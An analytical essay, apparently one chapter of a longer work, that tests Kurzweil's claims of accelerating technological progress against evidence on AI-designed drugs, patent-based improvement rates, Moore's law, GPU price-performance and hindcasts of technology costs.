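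AI has mostly improved the chemistry so far. Human trials begin with Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Phase 2 looks for evidence that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on large groups of patients. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic analysis of how AI-discovered molecules fare in these trials, which Dubach discusses in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the molecules passed Phase 1, a far higher rate than usual for drugs. About 40 per cent passed Phase 2, close to the industry's past average, though only a few had got that far. These results are what we would expect if AI designs safer molecules but isn't yet much better than people at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

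A count presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found that 117 drugs developed with the help of AI had entered human trials. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, 60 of them had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. Many are too recent to have got further, so these counts don't measure how often the drugs fail. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

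The first approval could come soon. The Japanese company Takeda has developed a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, which BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as AI-designed. In a Phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for a rival pill. Takeda says the FDA has accepted its application, based on results from nearly 3,000 patients, and will decide in the first quarter of 2027. But the rival pill blocks the same protein, so the designers of zasocitinib already had a promising target. Approval would be good evidence that computers can help design better molecules, but much weaker evidence that they can find new ways to treat disease.

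Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test of whether AI can help researchers choose what to test more quickly. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, its developers describe it as the first drug to enter human trials for which AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. They report positive results from Phase 2a, an early test of whether a drug works. If larger trials confirm these results and similar drugs follow, AI will have begun to speed up that choice.

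Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because AI systems learn from data and poor disease models produce poor data. Better biological experiments would have to come first, and those take time and money. He also points out that much of what people now call AI, including computational chemistry, has been part of drug research for decades, and that productivity fell for most of that time. Newer systems could still do better. Kurzweil expects simulations to begin replacing human trials by the end of the 2020s, but no results so far show that they can, and zasocitinib still had to go through Phase 3.

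### How fast most technologies improve

Sequencing and drug research are extreme cases, but Kurzweil claimed in Scientific American that any information technology, in biology as much as in computing, takes less than a year to double both its capacity and what it delivers for a given price. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT studied long performance records in two papers, one on information technologies in 2006 and one on energy technologies in 2008. They found that both groups improved exponentially, but that energy technologies generally improved more slowly.

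Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated rates of improvement for 1,757 fields, which together account for 97 per cent of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Nobody has measured performance over long periods in most of these fields, so they used patents instead. They started with 30 technologies whose rates of improvement were known. Technologies improved faster if their patents were central to the network of citations, meaning that many chains of citations between earlier and later inventions passed through them. They used a formula based on this relationship to estimate the rate for every field. The doubling times below are calculated from these estimates, which are continuous rates, so performance doubles every year in a field with a rate of 69 per cent.

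| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Managing client-server networks | 229% | 4 months |
| Routing and switching in computer networks | 114% | 7 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% | 20 months |
| Medical diagnostics | 23% | 3 years |
| Magnetic information storage | 19.5% | 3.6 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7% | 10 years |
| Enzyme methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules | 5.6% | 12 years |
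| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment | 1.9% | 36 years |

More than 60 per cent of the fields improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, so they take at least five and a half years to double in performance. Only 201 improve faster than computer chips, for which Singh and colleagues use a rate of 36.5 per cent a year. The 20 fastest all involve software.

These estimates contradict the claim that every information technology doubles about once a year. Magnetic storage is an information technology, and it takes more than three years to double. Of the 174 computing and communications fields, 68 improve no faster than chips. Among the 50 fields with the most patents, 11 double in a year or less, and nearly all of those concern software, networks or digital devices. Kurzweil is right that some fields improve this fast and that most of them are in computing. But a field does not reach that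 rate merely by starting to use computers. Drug research has used them for decades without reaching it.

The estimates for individual fields are uncertain. The 30 measured technologies cover less than 15 per cent of patents, and software, which has the highest estimates, has few long records of performance. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and an increase of 0.1 raises the estimated rate by 86 per cent, so a small error in centrality can greatly change the highest estimates. The formula can also miss a sudden change within a field. Its estimate for enzyme methods, which are closely related to sequencing, does not reflect the 900-fold fall in the cost of reading a genome over four years. The rate for pharmaceuticals is an estimate of technical performance, so it can be positive even though Scannell's measure, drugs per research dollar, fell for sixty years.

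Singh and colleagues treat the number of patents in a field as a rough measure of research effort. It explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in how fast fields improve, so a large field doesn't necessarily improve quickly. This is consistent with the finding that chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep up their pace, because that finding is about growing effort within one field over time.

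Centrality is a much better predictor, and Singh and colleagues suggest that central fields may improve faster because they benefit more from advances in other fields. That would support a weaker version of Ismail's rule, in which drawing on fast-improving technologies speeds up some fields much more than others.

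## How computing kept its pace through targets, limits and new methods

Many of the fastest-improving fields use computer chips, so it matters how chips kept improving for so long. Chip makers hired ever more researchers and sold ever more chips, but that doesn't explain why progress was so regular, or why it continued after particular ways of building computers had reached their limits.

### Planning to a timetable

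Moore made his first forecast in 1965, when nobody was using Moore's law as a target. He plotted the number of components per chip on a logarithmic scale, found that the points "fell close to a straight line" (quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*), and extended the line by ten years.

By the 1990s the whole chip industry was aiming to keep up with Moore's law. Smaller transistors require new machines for printing circuits onto silicon, new chemicals and new design software, and most of these come from different companies. A toolmaker may find no buyers if it finishes a machine two years before the other pieces are ready, and it may lose customers to a rival if it finishes two years late. The companies all gain from working to the same date, and they could use Moore's law to set it.

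American chip makers began writing these dates into a shared roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined them later in the decade. The roadmap set targets up to fifteen years ahead for how small transistors should be and what each kind of supplier would have to deliver. It marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where to work. The last edition appeared in 2016, when only four companies were still competing to make the smallest transistors.

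The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described trends of this kind as self-fulfilling prophecies. Companies invest enough to keep up because they expect their competitors to do so, and their investment makes the expectation come true. Randy Isaac, whom Kurzweil quotes, likewise described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the term "Moore's law", said that the law was really about what people believe, according to *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025).

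This account explains the regularity of progress better than its speed. A shared timetable discourages companies from falling behind and gives them little reason to get far ahead, but it can't make an improvement physically possible. Car makers could not have doubled fuel economy every two years just by agreeing to do so. Intel had every reason to meet its own schedule, yet it shipped its 10-nanometre chips in volume about three years late.

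The account also works less well outside the chip industry. The fastest supercomputers doubled in speed about every 1.3 years between 1965 and 2015, faster than transistor counts grew. Their speed also depends on memory, cooling, software and the networks that connect the chips, and the chip makers' roadmap had no target dates for most of these. Progress in chips also depends on customers. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years, so chip makers can pay for the next one only if sales keep growing, and they cannot decide among themselves how many computers people will buy.

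Computing was already improving rapidly before 1965, when there was no Moore's law to plan around. A defender of the account could answer that memory makers and software companies also plan around the law, but that may be true only since the 1970s.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see

Any single method eventually stops improving, and the usual description of how it does so is the logistic curve:

*L*(*t*) = *A*/(1 + e^(−(*t*−*M*)/*W*))

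Here *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and *W* sets how quickly it rises. Long before *M*, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

*E*(*t*) = *A*e^((*t*−*M*)/*W*)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *L*/*E* = 1 − *L*/*A*. A technology that has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling is therefore exactly a fraction *f* below its early exponential. The gap is 1 per cent when the technology is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 50 per cent when it is halfway there.

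The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that begin almost identically but have very different ceilings.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After six doublings, the two logistic curves differ by less than 6 per cent, although one ceiling is ten times the other. Few records of technology are precise enough to show such a small difference. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that among the AI chips companies bought in the last quarter of 2025, the best offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as the worst. Even perfect measurements at the start and end would not show whether growth has a ceiling, because an exponential with a doubling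 time just 1.5 per cent longer would also reach 60, the same value as the curve with the lower ceiling.

Once the gap is visible, little warning time remains. A technology at 10 per cent of its ceiling reaches the halfway point in about 3.2 of its original doubling times, or a little over six years if it originally doubled every two years.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) run into this problem with AI. They model its history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of methods, and fit the model to a running count of notable AI systems since the 1950s. They conclude that the present wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. But their data end in 2023, before the estimated peak in growth, so their estimate of where the wave will level off depends on a slight bend at the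 very end of the record.

They also find that a logistic curve fits the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential does. This is weak evidence, because a logistic curve has one more adjustable number and is practically an exponential when its ceiling is high enough, so it should rarely fit worse. Counts of papers and systems also measure how busy the field is, which can increase without the systems getting better, or the reverse.

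Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent decades forecasting with S-curves, regards exponential growth as the early part of logistic growth, because anything that grows by competing for limited resources must eventually slow down. A new method can start a new S-curve, but he thinks the series of S-curves can itself follow a larger one. He fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and concluded in 2002 that the rate of change had already peaked.

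Modis is right that a series of successful handovers doesn't rule out a ceiling for the series as a whole. His date for the peak is much less convincing, because it falls at the end of his data, where a logistic curve is hardest to estimate. The date also depends on which events count as milestones, a weakness it shares with Kurzweil's count of paradigm shifts.

### Five ways of building a computer

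The five methods that Kurzweil counts in computing, each taking over as the last approached its limits, are:

1. Electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census.
2. Machines built from relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes.
3. Vacuum tubes, as in the computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952.
4. Separate transistors, as in the machines used for the first space launches.
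5. Integrated circuits, the only one of the five to which Moore's law applies.

For the whole series of methods to stay on one exponential, each method has to raise the ceiling far enough and arrive soon enough. Suppose each provides ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, at two years per doubling. A new method is then needed every 20 years. If every successor comes five years late, the average doubling time rises from 2 to 2.5 years, and after a century the technology is only about a thousandth as good as it would have been. Its long-run growth is still roughly exponential, and ends only if no successor arrives.

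Computing is also a field where we already know that successor technologies appeared. Someone studying passenger aircraft in 1970 could have drawn a convincing series of S-curves from propellers to jets to supersonic flight with Concorde. But Concorde was too expensive for most airlines and retired in 2003, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

To show that the handovers in computing produced continuous growth, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, which he takes as evidence that the doubling time was shrinking. In the formula he fitted to them, the doubling time falls gradually from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

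Forty-nine machines in a century is only about one every two years. Famous machines may also be unrepresentative, since some became famous for being unusually good for their time.

### Did the doubling time keep shrinking?

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record of computing, beginning with calculation by hand in the nineteenth century. In 2007 he reported that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. He also found that the rate of progress rose sharply around the Second World War.

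A break of this kind can look like a smoothly shrinking doubling time. If a technology doubles slowly until 1945 and quickly from then on, a logarithmic chart shows a shallow line followed by a steep one. A smooth curve drawn through both lines bends upwards, and extending it gives a forecast of ever shorter doubling times. If there was only one break, the doubling time instead stays at its post-1945 level.

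The best statistical support for Kurzweil comes from Béla Nagy and colleagues, who in 2011 tested six long records of computation, data storage and data transmission. Five went back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six, but not a shrinking one. They doubted that such trends could last. Their result doesn't show whether the doubling time fell gradually, since a single jump in pace would rule out one constant doubling time for the whole period.

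The double exponential described the twentieth century reasonably well but failed as a forecast. Kurzweil's own later figure of sixteen months supports this conclusion.

In 2002 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the common versions of Moore's law had not been valid in recent decades. People quoted doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months and applied them to transistors, processor speed or the cost of computing, often without checking the figures. The following year he extended the criticism to Kurzweil's law. Kurzweil replied that his case rested on how much computing people get for their money, which depends on many innovations as well as the number of transistors.

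Kurzweil's choice of measure is sensible, and growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential whatever that time is. But Tuomi's complaint matters for prediction. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about a million and doubling every 24 months gives about 33,000, so two people who both believe in Moore's law can disagree by a factor of 32 about what it predicts.

### The end of faster clocks

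A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and for decades each new generation had a faster clock as well as more transistors. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard explained in 1974 why both were possible. Shrinking a transistor by 30 per cent in each direction halves its area. If engineers lower the voltage in proportion, the transistor also uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same space without producing more heat, and each one switches faster.

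Clock speeds rose from about 5 million steps per second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. They then almost stopped rising at about 3.5 billion, and some twenty years later desktop processors still run at less than twice that speed. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage worse. Engineers could therefore no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating.

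This removed half of the improvement that Kurzweil had counted on. He wrote in 2001 that every 24 months chips got twice as many transistors and ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Without faster clocks, only the doubling of transistors every two years was left.

Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if programmers can divide the work between the cores. Any part of a program that has to run one step at a time limits the gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law.

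Some work is much easier to divide. To draw an image, a computer does similar sums for millions of points, mostly at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies developed mainly for video games, contain thousands of simple cores to do this. Training an AI model turned out to require the same kind of arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers, so GPUs took over that work too. Computing kept much of its pace because the fastest-growing demand happened to suit parallel processing, though programs that cannot be divided gained far less.

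### What a transistor costs

Moore's law covers both the number of transistors per chip and the cost of each one, and its economic importance came from the falling cost. According to Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, a single transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them later cost less than $3. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the early decline in cost per transistor at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

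That decline appears to have ended for the most advanced chips, though people disagree about when. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation, which came out around 2011. Or-Bach, who reports the remark, had said the same in 2014. He runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, so he would benefit if ordinary chips stopped getting cheaper. But analysts without that commercial interest have since reached similar conclusions. Hutcheson, a long-standing champion of Moore's law, declared it dead in October 2025 because the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit into it.

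In an example from TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?*, a new generation of chips arrives after two years and fits 7 per cent more transistors into the same area. If costs rise with inflation of 4 per cent a year, that area costs 8.2 per cent more, so each transistor costs about 1 per cent more. When density still doubled with each generation, the same inflation would have made almost no difference.

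In the most recent estimate, *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) calculates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 with N5, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He expects it to cost around $11 with A16, three generations later. The figures come from a private model that he sells to investors, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than about its exact level. The cost is rising partly because factories have become more expensive. The equipment and buildings to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and an estimated $28 to $30 billion for the newest processes.

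Reports differ on how fast wafer prices are rising. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a price 66 per cent above that of the previous generation, while PhoneArena reports a rise of only 10 to 20 per cent. In the 1990s Moore said that his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30 per cent. The first figure is far above that limit and the second is below it, but because density now improves less than it used to, even the smaller rise could keep transistors from getting cheaper.

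Engineers who follow the industry's research expect little further help from smaller transistors. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in size, power consumption and cost "have slowed to a crawl". Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Transistors are still getting smaller, but measured by cost, Moore's law ended around then or a little earlier.

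### What a dollar buys in AI chips

The price-performance of computing for AI kept improving, even if transistors stopped getting cheaper. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, the dominant maker, released between 2007 and 2025, but they could find launch prices for only about two-thirds of them. Epoch AI instead estimated how much performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips from several companies.

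| What a dollar buys | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations per second, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 years |
| Processing performance, AI chips from several makers | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The number of bits is the precision of the arithmetic, and AI models need less precision than most scientific work. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between the chip and its memory. An earlier study by Epoch AI found doubling times of about 2.1 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used and about 3 years for the best GPUs available. Epoch's later estimate of the growth rate has an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 per cent a year, so there is no good evidence that progress has recently sped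 up.

Progress was uneven within those three recent years. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the next year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A forecaster who looked only at the first half of the period would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

Much of the gain came from specialisation rather than cheaper transistors. In 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores, which only multiply and add small tables of numbers. These and the earlier move to 16-bit arithmetic raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Nvidia has also taken chip space away from other uses, including the 64-bit arithmetic needed for many scientific simulations. AMD's rival to Nvidia's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast at this arithmetic. People who model the climate have not had the same exponential gains as people who train chatbots.

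Some of these gains can't be repeated many times. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed a thousandfold increase in AI performance over eight years, a pace known as Huang's law. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the claim compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. The later figure also assumes that half of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so these two changes together account for a factor of about eight. Going from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1 would provide at most two more doublings, and only if AI models still worked with so few bits.

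Memory may become the next bottleneck. The 16-bit performance of Nvidia's GPUs grew by 62 per cent a year, but their memory bandwidth grew by only 23 per cent. A chip that has to wait for data gets little benefit from faster arithmetic, so the actual improvement for some AI tasks must be smaller than the growth in peak performance.

Buyers also pay more for each chip. Launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by about 15 per cent a year, and Every's *The End of Moore's Law?* (2023) quotes Huang as saying in 2022 that falling chip prices are "a story of the past". But performance rose much faster than prices, so each dollar still bought more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about five and a half times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful. Part of the price is profit. Google's own chips, which Epoch values at what Google pays to have them made, offer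 up to two and a half times the average performance per dollar.

New methods did therefore succeed the old ones, and for AI they came soon enough to keep price-performance doubling about every two years. Kurzweil had expected different ones. In 2001 he thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, which has helped GPUs, but most processors are still essentially flat and made of silicon.

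They also did not keep to his schedule. Doubling every two years gives a gain of about 500 times over 18 years, or about 700 times after adjusting for inflation as Kurzweil does. He reports a gain of 11,200 times over the same period. His figures presumably describe the best machine available at each date, while Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the typical pace of one company's products. Even so, the difference is large for two measurements of what is supposed to be the same trend.

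In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, around 2023. By Epoch's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 90 thousand billion 16-bit operations per second. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 raises this to about 160 thousand billion, still less than a hundredth of what he predicted. Counting 4-bit operations instead, on chips that support them, would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 30. If the price-performance of 16-bit arithmetic keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will reach his figure in about 2037.

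## How accurately past trends have forecast technology costs

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy by 2023 was at least 30 times too high. But one missed forecast is weak evidence about technology in general. A better test is to make thousands of forecasts from old records, each using only the data available at some past date, and compare them with what actually happened. Researchers have made such forecasts, called hindcasts, for dozens of technologies.

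### Gas molecules and lasting shocks

Kurzweil (2006) expects accurate forecasts because, he argues, a vast number of projects add up to a predictable trend, even though nobody can predict whether a particular project will succeed. He compares this to a gas, whose overall behaviour can be predicted very precisely from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

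A gas is predictable because its molecules' random movements average out. The average of *N* independent quantities varies 1/√*N* times as much as one of them. With 100 quantities, the variation shrinks to a tenth, and with a trillion trillion, to a trillionth. Technology projects would average out equally well only if they were as numerous and independent as the molecules.

The record for transistors suggests that the projects that improve a technology do not contribute independently to its falling cost. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39 per cent a year, and the yearly fall varied by about half that average. If each project's contribution varied by as much as its average size, about four independent projects would produce this much variation. Far more than four teams were improving transistors, so much of the variation probably came from events that affected the whole industry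 at once, such as swings in demand, or from errors in the data.

Technology also differs from a gas in how long a disturbance lasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the cost of a technology as a random walk, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and *n* is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, is the technology's volatility.

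The more traditional approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treat every departure from it as temporary. If a shortage of raw materials pushes a technology's cost 20 per cent above its trend, the straight-line method predicts that the cost will return to the trend the following year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecasts for all later years are 20 per cent higher than they would have been.

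In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used the straight-line method to forecast solar costs from data up to 2009. Expensive materials had kept costs above the trend for several years, so the forecast begins with a sudden drop to the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average than the straight-line method, especially over short periods.

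### How forecast errors grow

Suppose a forecaster has a record of *m* yearly changes in cost, uses their average as the drift and looks τ years ahead. If the random-walk model is right, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost, as a multiple of the squared volatility, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so ten years of shocks typically produce ten times the squared error of one year, which makes the typical error about 3.2 times as large.

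The second term, τ²/*m*, comes from not knowing the true drift. The average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and any error in that average is repeated in each of the τ years forecast, which multiplies the squared error by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the records go back. For longer forecasts, the second term is larger.

The fraction at the front is there because forecasters must also estimate the volatility. It is 2 for a record of five changes and close to 1 for a long record.

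For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 from 37 yearly changes. Over ten years, the logarithm of cost should fall by 5, so cost should fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The formula gives 36/34 × (10 + 100/37), or about 13.5. Multiplying its square root, 3.67, by 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 0.88, equivalent to a factor of 2.4 in cost. So there is about a two-thirds chance that the actual fall will be between 62-fold and 358-fold.

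Transistor costs fell so quickly that a 2.4-fold error represents less than two years of progress (0.88/0.50). A forecaster could badly misjudge the cost in a given year and still predict nearly the right date for reaching a given cost.

This calculation assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice, disappointing years tend to follow one another (autocorrelation). With the amount of autocorrelation that best fits the hindcasts, the error for transistors rises to 3.3-fold, or 2.4 years of progress.

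The table applies the simpler formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's other estimates, again looking ten years ahead.

| Technology | Predicted fall in cost | Error of one standard deviation | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4,400-fold | 51-fold | 5 |
| Transistors | 148-fold | 2.4-fold | 2 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 90-fold | 4-fold | 3 |
| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 6 |
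| Beer | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 7 |
| Aluminium | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 15 |

Forecasts for technologies that improve slowly have small errors because the costs hardly change. Someone who predicts that beer will cost about the same in ten years won't be far wrong. Forecasts for technologies that improve quickly have much larger errors in cost, but those errors are equal to a few years of progress.

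The technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and differences in speed account for 87 per cent of the variation in volatility (*R*² = 0.87). Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this. They suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology must accept more risk for higher returns. Transistors were unusually steady for their speed, and Moore's law made people expect technology to be predictable. A technology that improved as fast as transistors would typically have a volatility of about 0.40, which would make the error in a ten-year forecast more than 4-fold.

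Progress becomes more predictable when averaged over years, rather than over projects. Total progress grows in proportion to time, while accumulated shocks grow only with the square root of time. For transistors, the expected error is about 18 per cent of the predicted progress after ten years and 14 per cent after twenty, with both error and progress measured in logarithms. This holds only if the average rate of progress and its volatility stay the same.

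### Thousands of forecasts from old data

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Many were industrial chemicals, with data from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The rest included computer hardware, energy technologies, household goods and food.

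"How predictable is technological progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) averaged the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost and extended that average into the future, repeating this for every year with enough data. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, including 6,391 for no more than twenty years ahead. The paper then divided each forecast's error by the volatility of the same five changes, so that errors could be compared across technologies as different as beer and computer memory.

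The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones when that part was 63 per cent. They chose this figure to produce the match, so the agreement in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. When the carry-over was estimated for each technology individually, it averaged only about 25 per cent, although such short records give unreliable estimates. The fit across horizons is better evidence, because adjusting one number was enough to match the errors at almost all of the twenty horizons.

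Farmer and Lafond also tested whether older data improved forecasts. A longer record gives a better estimate of the drift if rates of improvement are stable, but a forecaster should ignore the distant past if those rates change often. Errors kept shrinking as the record grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, by about as much as a constant drift would imply. The pattern was similar with even longer records, though only five technologies had enough data for the longest. This is some of the best evidence that exponential trends in cost persist.

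The forecasts were also nearly unbiased up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though far fewer records were long enough to test this.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes some smaller tests. In one, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. Every count from the next four years fell within the range they predicted, though four years is a short test. In another, based on aircraft records, a model of how technologies interact made better forecasts than either Moore's law or S-curves. The simplest trend is therefore not always the best forecast, and Farmer and Lafond offer it as a benchmark for other methods.

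### Technologies missing from the test

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their improvement was not statistically significant. They based that decision on the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, American corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 14 per cent a year.

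Leaving out technologies that never improved may not have made the forecasts look much more accurate, because a cost with no trend is easy to forecast if it also fluctuates little. Refined cane sugar is one of the 13 left out, but Nagy and colleagues included it in their earlier study and found it among the easiest technologies to forecast.

A technology that improves for ten years and then gets more expensive is a bigger problem. After those ten years, a forecaster would predict further improvement and be badly wrong. But the later cost increase may leave the technology with no significant improvement over its whole record, which would exclude it from the test. The selection can therefore remove some of the worst forecasts because of the same cost increases that made them wrong.

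To check their results, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the 53 technologies. They also gave every technology equal weight, extended the longest forecasts to 73 years and simulated more extreme shocks. None of this changed the main findings. But the random samples all came from technologies that had passed the selection, so the checks don't measure the effect of that selection. Repeating the hindcasts with all 66 technologies would be a better test.

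The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either, because each had a published cost record, and people are more likely to study a technology that has improved. In a related study using much of the same database, Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased because it comes from published experience curves. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. One example they give is carbon capture and storage, which oil companies have done commercially for fifty years without making it any cheaper.

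The hindcasts therefore support a narrower claim than Kurzweil's. When a technology's costs have been falling, they usually keep falling at a similar rate, and the forecasts have errors of a known size. The hindcasts don't help predict which technologies will start to improve.

They also weaken his distinction between information technologies and other technologies. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has "spoiled and deeply confused" people. They found that computing improved unusually fast, but that its curve had much the same shape as those of other technologies.

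### Forecasting from time or from production

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Two were the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law. A third used only annual output, to capture the savings from larger-scale production. The others were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that each combined two of the simpler ones.

Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The formula based on annual output did worse over short periods. One of the combinations, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A short record isn't enough to separate the effects of time and production, and a small error in estimating each effect can ruin a forecast.

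Differences between technologies affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as differences between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were the easiest to forecast, whichever formula was used. The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law therefore matters less than it may seem, at least while production keeps growing at its usual pace.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using random walks for both laws. Their test gave Wright's law an advantage because it used each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better, because cumulative production usually grows steadily.

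Wright's law should give smaller errors only if production growth has varied, because the variation makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. Even for solar modules, whose production growth varied more than that of most products, the variation reduces only the τ²/*m* term of the error, by about 15 per cent. For a ten-year forecast based on forty years of data, the whole error would shrink by less than 2 per cent.

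An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law much better than a time trend. Most of the later evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers using much of the same data. Farmer co-wrote all three large hindcasting studies and the study by Way and colleagues. The agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same result with different technologies.

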